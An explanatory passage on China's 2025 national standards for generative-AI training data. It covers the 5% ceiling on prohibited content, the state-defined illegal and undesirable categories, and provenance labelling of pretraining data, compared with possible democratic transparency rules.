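The main document is a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. A draft, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires providers to assess each source before collecting from it, and bars them from collecting if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" information. A guide by the company Tech Jack Solutions gives the same 5% ceiling for the final standard, but describes it as a limit on the training data as a whole.

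The draft's rule would exclude all of a forum with 6% of its posts in the forbidden categories, while a limit on the whole dataset would let a developer keep the forum if the rest of the corpus was clean enough.

The state defines those categories. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* counts eleven types of illegal information and nine of undesirable information, and confirms that "training data" includes pretraining data. The first illegal type is content that opposes the basic principles of China's constitution, while the undesirable types include exaggerated headlines. Tech Jack Solutions also cites separate national measures on generative AI that refer to "core socialist values". An earlier draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, covered how models should answer questions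 about China's political system and history. It also called for more foreign-language text in training data, so the official aims went beyond narrowing the corpus.

Developers still have plenty of room to follow their own tastes within these limits. An engineer who disliked romance novels could presumably leave them all out without breaking the 5% rule, but one who admired dissident essays could not use a site that consisted mostly of them. The content rules therefore put official values above private ones on political subjects and leave most literary choices to developers. How strictly the rules work in practice is uncertain. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), its introduction to the English translation, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

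A companion standard on pretraining data, in force since the same day, is useful regardless of anyone's politics. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards* reports that developers must label every data sample with details such as its source, web address and dataset name. Neither California nor the EU requires records that detailed. An inspector could use these records to find where a page came from, but not why somebody chose it.

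A democratic government could require similar records, along with dated reasons for data choices and tests of the finished model, without deciding which opinions a corpus may contain. OMB's question about vendors' bias tests is a small step in that direction. To make developers answerable to more than the government in power, the rules would also have to give independent researchers access to the evidence.
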